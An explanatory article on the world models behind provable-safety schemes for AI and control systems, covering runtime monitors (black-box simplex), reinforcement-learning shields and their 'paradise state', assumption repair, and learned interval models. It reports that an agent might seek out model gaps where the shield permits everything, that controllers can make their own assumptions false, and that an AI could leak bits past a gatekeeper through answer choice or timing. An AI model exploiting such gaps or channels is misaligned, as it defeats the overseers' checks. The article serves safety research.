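Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, suggests a more modest proof in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing else. This requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. The board would still have to answer the biological question, and scientists couldn't synthesize a new sequence until the board approved it.

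Hatfield-Dodds replied under the same post that it is "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound, non-vacuous overapproximations, meaning ones narrow enough to prove something useful. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility and to advanced AI when they discuss importance. Ammann limits the approach to domains with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. This makes the feasibility claim more plausible, but it leaves out much of what people use AI for.

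Hatfield-Dodds also makes a weaker objection, that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A conditional guarantee still needs monitoring to check whether its condition holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a gatekeeper needs much more knowledge than an attacker, because it has to bound the side effects of every plan it approves, while an attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work and can ignore its side effects.

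### Black-box simplex, step by step

Ammann's remaining defence is that a monitor can detect when the world departs from the model and hand control to a more cautious system. Engineers have used this arrangement for decades under the name Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how a high-performance but not fully verified controller runs the system until a monitor detects an imminent safety violation and switches to a simple backup controller. In an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre.

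The traditional design needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their design has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module, and only the decision module has to be correct. It always holds a stored list of commands that it has already checked. Each time step goes as follows:

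1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller adds a list of further commands that should bring the system to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module checks the combined list against a model of the system. It accepts the list only if the system stays safe under every disturbance in the model, even if the last command repeats forever. Otherwise it keeps the old list.
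4. The decision module carries out the first command on the list it now holds and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.
5. The system moves to its next state, and the cycle starts again.

If either controller proposes something dangerous, the decision module rejects it and continues with the old list, which is still safe from the current state. Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system never becomes unsafe, provided it starts with a safe list. A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one about usefulness. Under that theorem, the advanced controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to recover and the other two components are as good as possible.

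In a simulation of black-box simplex, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side, and the decision module overrode the advanced controller ten times. The robots had to stay more than 1.7 units apart, and the closest any two came was 1.724. In another simulation, with three F-16s, a collision-avoidance system built from neural networks let two of the planes pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-box simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, and the required minimum was 1,500.

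Ammann values this design because it shortens the period over which anyone has to verify the advanced AI. The decision module only has to check that the next few actions leave a way back, which answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. But the way back has to be safe indefinitely, and this can be hard to prove if the model allows too many possible behaviours. In one experiment, Mehmood and colleagues let each component of a robot's position and velocity change by up to 0.02 at every step and calculated the effect over 12 steps. If nothing corrected these small changes, a robot commanded to stand still could drift more than 30 units in 100 steps, on a circle only 20 units across. No fixed list of commands is safe forever in such a model. The modeller would have to limit the total drift, or the backup would have to react to it.

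### When the fallback depends on the same model

Black-box simplex protects against bad controllers but not against a bad model, because the decision module uses the model to check every list. If the real wind is stronger than any wind in the model, the stored list may be as dangerous as the command it replaced. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model, which they don't consider too burdensome because conventional control theory assumes one too.

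The F-16 tests can't reveal this problem, since they used the same aircraft model to check the plans and to simulate flying them. In a test with fifteen aircraft, the closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet of each other, where the limit was 1,500. The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet, so the extra 1,000 feet would absorb some error in the model, but the proof doesn't establish how much.

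Dalrymple and colleagues address the problem with an example of a self-driving car whose backup system has its own world model, with weaker assumptions. This helps only if the main system leaves the backup enough room to stop. In the case of the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, the main controller assumes a dry road and would start braking 22 m from the wall, while the backup assumes a wet road and needs 40 m. If the monitor detects the water only when the car starts to brake, the backup takes control 18 m too late. The main controller therefore has to start braking 40 m from the wall on dry roads too, unless a sensor can detect the water earlier. The backup's more cautious model thus restricts the car even when the backup never takes over.

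A fallback also works only if the system can still reach a safe state. A robot can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a laboratory can't recall a virus that has already spread.

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to generative AI. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a safe state as one from which some policy would let the AI avoid all future failures. These states belong to the AI's internal representation of the world, and a decoder translates them into states of the world itself. If the representation leaves out something that would prevent a recovery, the AI may rely on that recovery anyway, like the driver at the crossing whose model included an exit that didn't exist. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that robotics has methods for telling whether an approximate boundary around the safe states is conservative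 or optimistic, but nobody has yet applied them systematically to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots.

### What the AI may still do

A gatekeeper has to refuse some safe plans even if its world model is perfect. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the example of a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe. The plan is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution, because then the AI never reaches the safe. But searching for a million steps without finding a solution wouldn't show that none exists. The paper proves that a gatekeeper that relies on checkable certificates cannot admit every safe plan while refusing every unsafe one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for automatic guardrails, the programs that decide which of an AI agent's actions may run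 on a computer.

These theorems are less damaging than they sound because a gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every plan, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* also shows. It needs a checkable set that includes every plan it must admit and none that it must reject. Developers can ask the AI to write plans within that set. The practical question is how much useful work those plans can still do once the world model is broad enough to be sound.

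The hardest case may be an AI that can manipulate the people who read its answers. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her post contains a partial answer, which is for the gatekeeper to demand proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its decision conveys at most one bit. Without the proof of uniqueness, an AI choosing among 1,024 correct designs could convey ten bits through its choice.

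Another commenter developed this into a model of people. It assumes that no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate anyone, and it limits people to N uses of the system. The assumption is simple and plausibly sound if N is small. But nobody knows a good value for N, and the AI might send extra bits through the time or energy it takes to answer. Even if developers solved both problems, people could use such a system only for questions with a single provably correct answer. It couldn't hold a conversation, give advice or draft a letter. The commenter who raised the question of psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within such limits, which would directly measure how much the broad model restricts the system's usefulness.

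### Where ARIA's programme stands

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it in early 2024 to show that frontier AI can work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had planned to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but he now expected many of those abilities to arrive without ARIA's help, so he cancelled the funding competition. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, which combine software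 with physical processes. People who can use a high-risk AI directly don't need to go through a gatekeeper, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that such AI might not become openly available.

Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out a new thesis for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. He moves the £18 million for machine learning into tools for modelling and verification, and describes a timely international consensus on gatekeepers as less likely. He also predicts that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The thesis therefore includes work on runtime monitors and on tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

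Proofs about software are already getting easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This fits Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models of the physical world, and it supports Ammann's view of what must still be taken on trust.

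ARIA still supports work on overapproximation. Its *Funded projects* page still describes the goal of the programme's theory teams as a mathematical language in which people can "soundly over approximate" many domains, and several of those projects are still active. But the main applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then try to break the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for one batch of proposals.

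Software is an easier place to start because the environment model can be smaller. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating code from one language to another, the model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Attacks on the translated code will test whether that description is complete, but not whether anyone can build a sound and useful model of a power grid or a human cell.

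SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, is the closest the programme comes to such a test. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply chains. ARIA's description of the project doesn't include how many workable plans those models would rule out. The F-16 simulations provide one comparison of this kind, but of controllers rather than environment models. With four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept every pair at least 5,342 feet apart, while black-box simplex let a pair come within 1,600 feet and made much smaller changes to the planned routes. Both kept the aircraft safe, so most of the extra distance was unnecessary in that test.

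## What does each error do to a shield?

A shield's model determines which actions the agent may take in each situation, so engineers can work out exactly which actions the shield would block or permit by mistake if a number in the model were wrong. In contrast, nobody can yet say which workable plans a world model of a power grid or a human cell would rule out.

### From a model to a list of permitted actions

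Alshiekh and colleagues start from two automata, simple machines that change state as they read inputs. At every step, both read an observation of the environment and the agent's action. The *specification automaton* tracks whether the requirement still holds and enters an error state as soon as something forbidden happens. The *abstraction automaton* is the environment model. It tracks whether events are still possible according to the model and enters its own error state when they are not.

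The program combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the system. Each position pairs a state from each automaton. The environment chooses the next observation, and then the system chooses an action. Because the environment model is nondeterministic, the environment may choose any observation the model allows. The system loses if the requirement fails while the environment is still behaving as modelled.

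Next the program finds the *winning region*, the set of positions from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. It starts with every position that is not already lost. It then removes any position where some observation would leave the system without an action that stays inside the set, and repeats this until there are no more positions to remove. The shield permits an action exactly when it leads to a position in the winning region.

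A *pre-shield* gives the agent the list of permitted actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is not on the list. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both come from the same winning strategy. A modelling error therefore affects both alike.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the requirement as long as the environment behaves in ways the model allows. They also prove "minimal interference", which means that whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which the action creates a risk that no later choice can remove. That environment need not be the real one, so a shield built from an overinclusive model can satisfy the theorem and still repeatedly block harmless actions.

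### A water tank with the wrong inflow

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as their running example. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn which water levels use the least heating energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least 3 seconds.

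The shield therefore has to account for the next three seconds. In that time, an open valve may let in 6 litres while nobody draws any water. The level may not exceed 99 in whole litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 99 − 3 × 2 = 93. After the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

Alshiekh and colleagues calculate the upper limit only for the true inflow. The other rows below follow from the same calculation. In every row, the true inflow can reach 2 litres per second.

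| Maximum inflow in the model | Shield forbids opening above | What follows in the real tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 l/s | 96 litres | The level can reach 102 and the tank overflows |
| 2 l/s | 93 litres | The level reaches 99 at most in the three seconds |
| 4 l/s | 87 litres | The shield blocks safe refills between 87 and 93 |
| 33 l/s | No limit works | No shield exists |

The model with 4 l/s wastes capacity. If the heater runs most cheaply at around 92 litres, the agent can't hold the level there, because the shield blocks it from topping up the tank. Anyone who watches the tank for a while can notice this. The model with 1 l/s looks better in daily use because it allows more. Its error shows only when the agent opens the valve between 93 and 96 litres while water is flowing in at close to full speed and nobody is drawing much. An agent could train for a long time without meeting that combination.

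At 33 l/s the specification becomes unrealizable. A tank with 1 litre left could then reach 100 litres within the three seconds that the valve must stay open. The controller can't leave the valve closed either, because the tank might empty in the next second.

In a simulation of the tank, learning agents reached the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones got there much sooner. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields in two grid worlds, using exact models. These results show how well a shield works when its model is right, but they don't measure the effect of either error.

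### Outside the model, the shield permits everything

When the abstraction automaton enters its error state, the real environment has done something the model excludes. This counts as a win for the system in the game. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such positions into one *paradise state*, which no action can leave. Since the shield permits every action that stays in the winning region, it permits every action from then on.

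Suppose the model of the tank assumes an inflow of at most 1 l/s, and the shield reads the level every second. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 96 litres. A second later the gauge reads 98, although the model allows at most 97, so the shield enters the paradise state. Closing the valve early would now prevent an overflow, though it would break the rule about wear. The shield permits that, but it also permits leaving the valve open until the tank overflows. It even stops guarding against an empty tank, although the model's limit on how fast users draw water was correct.

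This rule is needed because if leaving the model counted as a loss for the system, the environment could win any game by doing something impossible, and no shield would exist. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the system to work only in environments that conform to the abstraction. But their construction provides no weaker guarantee when the environment doesn't conform, so one omitted behaviour can remove all of the protection.

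The rule also affects actions whose consequences the modeller forgot. If the model of a warehouse allows nothing to happen after a robot pushes a door, pushing the door leads directly to paradise, so the shield permits it. The proof that this action is safe is vacuous, like a proof about an empty model. A learning agent might come to seek out such gaps, because in this framework it can read the shield's state. If it earns more reward when the shield blocks nothing, it has a reason to repeat whatever broke the model.

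Shields that keep no record of past events fail differently. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* stores a risk for every action in every state of the model and looks up the current state at each step. A lookup table computed for 1 l/s would let the tank overflow repeatedly without detecting that the model was wrong, but it would still keep the tank from running dry. When every available action is too risky, the tool falls back on the least risky ones, but this fallback relies on the same model, as does the one in black-box simplex.

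### Grids that are too coarse

Overinclusive models more often come from the way programs simplify continuous quantities, such as position and speed, than from an engineer entering a wrong value like 33 l/s. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) studies shields that divide these quantities into a grid of cells. A coarse grid, like the 100 m track segments at the level crossing, allows movements that the real system can't make.

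Their simplest example is an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and so never hits it. On a coarse square grid, the cells next to the obstacle contain some points that lead into it, so the program marks these cells unsafe. It then marks the cells that can lead to those, and so on until no safe cell remains. If the grid uses the angle and the distance from the centre instead, each orbit stays in its own row of cells, so the unsafe marks don't spread from one row to another.

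The same thing happened with a cart that balances a pole. A grid of 20 × 20 cells left no safe cell, while a grid of 30 × 30 produced a working shield. Finer grids can become expensive, however. For a ball that the controller must keep bouncing, Brorholt and colleagues needed 520,000 cells and 19 minutes of computing. When they described the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, 650 cells and 1.3 seconds were enough. (Their program estimates the steps between cells by sampling points, which can leave some real steps out.)

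An intermediate case is a shield that exists but blocks too much. Brorholt and colleagues trained an agent to steer a satellite past several obstacles towards targets. The shield on the square grid treated a wide area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying straight ahead there was harmless. The agent trained with this shield scored 0.786, worse than the 1.123 scored by an agent without any shield. An agent whose shield used angles and distances scored 1.499. The wide unsafe area may not explain the whole difference between the two shielded agents' scores, since neither shield was more permissive than the other everywhere.

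Yu warns that frequent unnecessary stopping doesn't resolve the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and asks evaluators to report false alarms and task success as well as safety. Operators may also switch off a shield that interrupts them too often. But a cautious shield can still let the agent do its task. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent had to get past an adversary that walked a fixed patrol route. The shield assumed the adversary would behave as badly as possible, but the agent still soon learned to reach the goal.

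### Repairing a specification that no controller can meet

When no shield exists, engineers have to change the model, the requirement or the machine. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) change the model in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*. Given an unrealizable specification φ, they look for an environment assumption ψ that makes "if ψ, then φ" realizable and restricts the environment as little as possible.

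One of their examples is a simplified version of a real hardware specification. The environment can send a request or a cancel signal, and the controller can send a grant. Every request must eventually get a grant, but the controller may not send one in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. No controller can guarantee this, because the model lets the environment send cancel signals forever. Assuming that the environment never cancels makes a controller possible, but that controller ignores the cancel signal. If real users cancel now and then but never forever, the first model was overinclusive and the second is underinclusive. The much milder assumption that cancelling eventually stops if a request is still waiting for its grant would have been enough.

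Their algorithm looks for such milder assumptions in two steps. It first finds every position from which the two sides could still meet the specification if they cooperated, and forbids only the environment moves that leave this set. It then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to keep making certain moves if they keep becoming available. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the algorithm instead finds a set from which no single condition can be dropped.

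But a minimal assumption can still be false, because "minimal" refers only to how little it restricts the environment. Chatterjee and colleagues derive the assumption from the specification alone. In the level-crossing model with a top speed of 100 m/s, suppose that each train keeps the speed at which it trips the sensor. The algorithm would then add the assumption that every train travels below 60 m/s. That limit depends on how long the gates take to close, not on which trains use the line. If no real train exceeds 50 m/s, the assumption is true and the repair makes a useful proof possible. If some trains run at 70 m/s, the repair removes them from the model and the proof succeeds, even though the original proof failed because the gates were too slow for those trains.

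The repair can also produce an unsafe controller when a safe one exists. Suppose a hospital robot must deliver medicine within ten minutes, by either the east or the west corridor, without getting caught in a door. The model allows the door in each corridor to close on the robot, so no controller can guarantee success. In reality only the west door ever does this, and a robot that always went east would be safe. The algorithm repairs the model by assuming that neither door closes on the robot, because the robot would fail if either did. The repaired model therefore omits a real danger that the original included, and the new controller may go west.

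A smaller repair would forbid only one of the doors from closing, but the specification gives no basis for choosing the correct one. Assuming that at least one of the doors is harmless wouldn't help either, because the robot would have no information about which one. Chatterjee and colleagues prove with a similar example that there may be no single weakest assumption. Somebody then has to inspect the actual building to choose between assumptions. The computed assumption is most useful as a question to check against the real environment, such as "do all trains on this line stay below 60 m/s?"

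### Controllers that make their assumptions false

A guarantee of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" also holds if the assumptions are false, and a synthesis program can exploit this. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring one of them.

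Their formal example is a controller that must answer every request in the next step. The specification assumes that the environment keeps sending requests but doesn't repeat one until it has received an answer. A controller that never answers meets this specification, because the environment must then break one assumption by sending a second request or the other by staying silent. The controller has made its own environment model underinclusive, even if the model described the users accurately before the controller started running.

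Chatterjee and colleagues exclude assumptions that the system can falsify in this way by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. A widely used class of specifications called GR(1), or generalized reactivity of rank 1, also offers some protection. Its assumptions and guarantees consist of starting conditions, rules for every step, and things that must happen again and again. The controller must obey its rules for every step at least until the environment breaks one of its own, so it can no longer refuse an answer that is due in the next step. But if it only has to answer *eventually*, refusing breaks no rule at any particular step, and Bloem and colleagues show that the loophole returns.

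Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools often produce controllers that actively prevent an assumption from holding. Their algorithm accepts only controllers that always leave the environment able to do what it must do repeatedly. The computation it needs grows at the same rate as the usual method's.

Bloem and colleagues argue that correctness in the usual sense is only one of four goals, which they phrase as instructions to the controller:

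- **Be Correct!** Meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be Lazy!** Meet them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never Give Up!** If the worst case is hopeless, still try, since the worst case may not happen.
- **Cooperate!** Where possible, help the environment to keep the assumptions.

They imagine an air-traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If more arrive, a controller that is merely correct may serve none of them, because it has no obligations left. A better controller would respond a little more slowly or turn away one plane. Much like the first controller, a shield in its paradise state has no obligations left toward its agent.

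Bloem and colleagues find that every existing method falls short of at least one goal. Robust synthesis, for example, keeps small violations of the assumptions from causing large violations of the guarantees. But it optimises for the worst case, so the controller may do less than it could in better conditions. Another method warns a human operator some steps before a possible failure, which helps only where a human can take over.

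### Repairing a shield while it runs

A shield that detects a false assumption could then correct its model. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for GR(1) specifications. A checker compares every step with the assumptions. When an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. It then tests whether a controller can still meet the original guarantees. If none can, the system weakens the guarantees too, guided by examples of how the environment could force a failure. Finally, it computes a new shield.

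The first experiment simulates a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and must stop after methane appears, since pumping could then cause an explosion. In the original model, high water and methane never occur together. This assumption held during training but not during the later evaluation. When both occur, the two guarantees contradict each other, so the repair weakens the first one to "pump after high water if there is no methane".

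| Controller | Success in training | Success in evaluation | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield in the table enforces both guarantees when some action satisfies both, and otherwise allows any action. In the evaluation, it kept the mine out of states where no action does 99% of the time, but it still broke the methane rule in every run. Two other methods, which train agents to respect limits without a shield, succeeded in all training runs but only about 1% of evaluation runs. The adaptive shield was as safe as the controller that was given the repaired rules in advance, and it earned a better reward.

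But Georgescu and colleagues measured the 100% success rate against the repaired guarantees, so a run in which the water stayed high for as long as the methane lasted still counted as a success. Logic alone couldn't determine which guarantee to weaken. They chose to weaken the pumping rule because they judged an explosion to be the worse outcome.

The second experiment uses the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The model assumes that the submarine starts with at most 64 units of oxygen and uses one per step under water. In the evaluation, consumption doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 units. A fixed shield built from the original model, which had been perfect in training, failed in every evaluation run. The adaptive shield never let the submarine run out of oxygen, but to do so it dropped the goal of rescuing divers at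 the two deepest levels. Its average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield given the faster consumption rate from the start and 20 to 22 for the two methods without shields, which stayed safe by acting very cautiously.

This test was easier than a real surprise would be because the designers had already put a "faster rate" variable into the model and described its effect. They had then assumed that it would never switch on, so the repair only had to delete part of that assumption. If the submarine had sprung a leak that no variable described, the checker would have had no already described behaviour to restore.

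Oxygen consumption also doubled early enough for the submarine to surface. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step from a maximum of 92, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the bottom. At the doubled rate, this takes 46 units of oxygen, and the submarine had 48 left. If consumption had doubled with only 40 units left, a submarine at the bottom could not have surfaced in time, and the system would have had to weaken the oxygen guarantee itself. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired shield can always continue from the current state, but their proof allows the guarantees to have been weakened.

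Some assumptions are impossible to check in this way. Georgescu and colleagues also tried adding a requirement that high water must always clear eventually. This was unrealizable because methane could stay forever, so they assumed that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for at least two steps. This assumption is safe in the simulation, where methane clears with a probability of 25% at each step. In a real mine, no finite observation could refute it, since a methane-free period might still come later. The checker can only warn that it has been waiting a long time for one. Georgescu and colleagues also note that the method needs a model with a finite number of distinct states, and that repairs can be slow when specifications are large.

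Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, keep the requirement unchanged and extend what the robot can do. Their robot carries a cup between two tables and assumes that obstacles never move. In one run, somebody moved a stone onto the table where the robot had planned to put a block. The robot stopped, relaxed the assumption in 0.4 seconds, and spent 16 seconds working out a new skill, which was to put the block where the stone had been. It then carried on. It also recovered when the cup became empty on the way and when a cone moved into its path. If the program finds no suitable skill, the robot stops and reports the problem to the user.

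Standing still for 16 seconds is usually acceptable for a robot on a factory floor, but not for a car on a motorway. The relaxed model also remains narrow because, for obstacles, Meng and Kress-Gazit add only the exact change the robot has just observed, for the same robot action and with every other object in the same place. If somebody moves the same stone to a different table, the robot has to stop and repair its model again.

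## What happens when the environment model is learned from data?

The hospital robot's engineers could not tell from the specification which of the two corridor doors might close on the robot. They could inspect the building, or send the robot through each corridor many times and count the accidents. Counting also works for systems with thousands of states, but the engineers still have to decide what the model should include about events they have rarely or never seen.

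### A best estimate or an interval

Learned models often take the form of a *Markov decision process*, which lists the states of a system, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The simplest way to estimate these probabilities is to use observed frequencies. Suppose the robot has driven through the west corridor 100 times and the door has never closed on it. The estimated probability of an accident is then zero, so the model contains no accidents at this door. But if the door closes on the robot an average of once in 1,000 trips, the robot still has about a 90% chance of completing 100 trips without an accident. The model would then be underinclusive, and no one could tell from the data.

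The alternative is an interval that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. If an event has probability p, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^N. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard choice, allows a total chance τ of missing the true value and assigns half of it to each end. For an event that has never occurred, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)^N falls to τ/2:

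upper limit = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

With τ = 0.05, the upper limit is 3.6% after 100 samples and 0.037% after 10,000.

A model that gives a set of possible probabilities for each action, such as these intervals, is a *robust Markov decision process*. A proof about it must hold even for the worst probabilities in the set. If every interval contains the true value, the model is a sound overapproximation. It is usually overinclusive because it also allows accident rates far above the real one, but more samples reduce the excess.

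### What no number of samples can rule out

The upper limit gets closer to zero as N grows but never reaches it. Without further assumptions, an interval model therefore allows every action to lead to every state, including a crash that has never been observed after that action. After 10,000 samples of each action, the chance of such a crash may still be up to 0.037% per step. Over 1,000 steps, the worst-case risk is 31%. With no time limit, it approaches 100%, and no shield can be built.

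*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this. One is to assume the engineers already know which transitions are possible and need to learn only their probabilities. The other is to assume every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. Suppose p_min is 1% and the robot has reached the far end of the corridor on all of its first 368 trips. The lower limit on that outcome's probability is then just above 99%, so any other outcome must have a probability below 1%. The assumption rules out such outcomes, so the engineers can remove them from the model.

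Both assumptions are reasonable in a video game, where a programmer wrote the rules. In a hospital, a door that closes on the robot once in 5,000 trips would violate the p_min assumption, and the model would probably omit the accident. The stated 95% confidence covers only bad luck in the sampling, not the possibility that p_min is wrong. The samples can't reveal that error because the events that violate the assumption are too rare to appear in them.

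### Four shields in six environments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build shields from interval models. Each shield tracks a *violation budget*, the remaining allowed probability of breaking the specification. Before each action, it checks that the expected budget required afterwards, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, does not exceed the remaining budget.

Suppose the hospital robot's total chance of an accident must not exceed 5%, and the east corridor is known to be safe. After 100 samples of the west corridor, one trip through it counts as a risk of up to 3.6%, which leaves about 1.4 percentage points. That is too little for a second trip, so the robot has to go east from then on. After 10,000 samples, the same limit allows 139 trips through the west corridor. A shield built from the best estimate treats these trips as having no risk and permits any number of them.

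Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) the shield permits is safe in the interval model. Under some further conditions, the shield also permits every safe policy. Any unnecessary caution then comes from the width of the intervals.

The researchers tested the method in two variants of each of three environments:

- **Media streaming.** The agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. In one variant it must not use its fast download more than 50 times in 100 steps, and in the other it must keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below. It has to succeed with a probability of at least 50% in both.
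- **Colour bomb gridworld.** The agent moves around a 15 × 15 grid and slips 10% of the time. It must avoid bombs with a probability of at least 50%. In the other variant, it must reach medical help within ten steps of touching a bomb, and stay there for a further step, with a probability of at least 99%.
- **Pacman.** The agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost with a probability of at least 95%, or 50% in a variant where it sometimes slips.

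They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and set the overall confidence of the interval models at 95%. They then trained agents with four kinds of shield, using three random seeds and evaluating safety on 15 episodes.

| Shield built from | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | Reference case | Reference case |
| Best estimates | Often below the threshold with small and moderate samples | Often high |
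| Intervals, with the possible transitions known | Met the threshold whenever a shield could be built | Low with few samples, close to the reference with many |
| Intervals, with only p_min known | Met the threshold whenever a shield could be built | Low with few samples, close to the reference with many |

With few samples, the interval shields were much safer than they had to be, so the agents received less reward. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no policy could meet the threshold, so there was no shield to test. The method that was given only p_min also needed a minimum number of samples to work out which transitions exist.

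The intervals are wide partly because they must all be right at once. The grid has 225 states with 5 actions each, and each action might lead to any of the 225 states, so there are 253,125 possible transitions. If the intervals share the permitted 5% error equally, the upper limit for an unseen event is 15% after 100 samples and 0.16% after 10,000. For a single interval allowed the full 5% error, the limit after 100 samples would be 3.6%.

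The experiments are better at exposing bad shields than at confirming good ones. If all 15 evaluation episodes are safe, the formula for unobserved events still gives an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate. Pooling the three seeds lowers the limit to 7.9%, still too high to confirm a threshold of 95% or 99%, so the main evidence for thresholds that strict is the theorem.

The samples also came from a simulator, which let the researchers try every action in every state, including fatal ones, as often as they liked. At 20,000 per state and action, the small grid alone needs 22.5 million samples. A real robot can't drive into a closing door thousands of times to find out how often it gets caught.

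### Learning the model from mistakes

An agent without a simulator has to collect its data by acting, so a shield that blocks every unfamiliar action would also stop the agent from learning. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that starts with no model and, unlike the interval methods, permits any action whose outcome it has not yet observed.

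A program records everything the agent does and what follows, arranges these histories in a tree, and merges points from which the system seems to behave in the same way. The program uses the merged tree as the environment model and regularly computes a new shield from it. Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions before the agent has tried them. For example, if hitting a wall was harmful in one place, the shield may block a similar move elsewhere. If the tree has no record of an action, the program adds a transition to an extra state that counts as safe, much like the paradise state in the original shields.

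Waga and colleagues compared the dynamic shield with ordinary learning on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. The shield reduced the number of bad episodes on every task but did not eliminate them. In a car-racing game, it prevented about 77% of the episodes in which the car left the road and kept spinning. In a grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of bad episodes per training run fell only from 6,996 to 5,623.

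The merging can also make the model overinclusive. In the same grid, the trained controller was safe in 73% of test episodes with the shield and 80% without one. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration by treating harmless moves as similar to harmful ones. They prove safety only in the limit, once the agent has explored every action the shield permits in episodes long enough to reach every state. The proof also requires the system to always respond the same way to the same actions by the controller and the environment. The method therefore suits a game or a cheap robot, which can fail thousands of times while the shield is being learned.

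### How small errors add up

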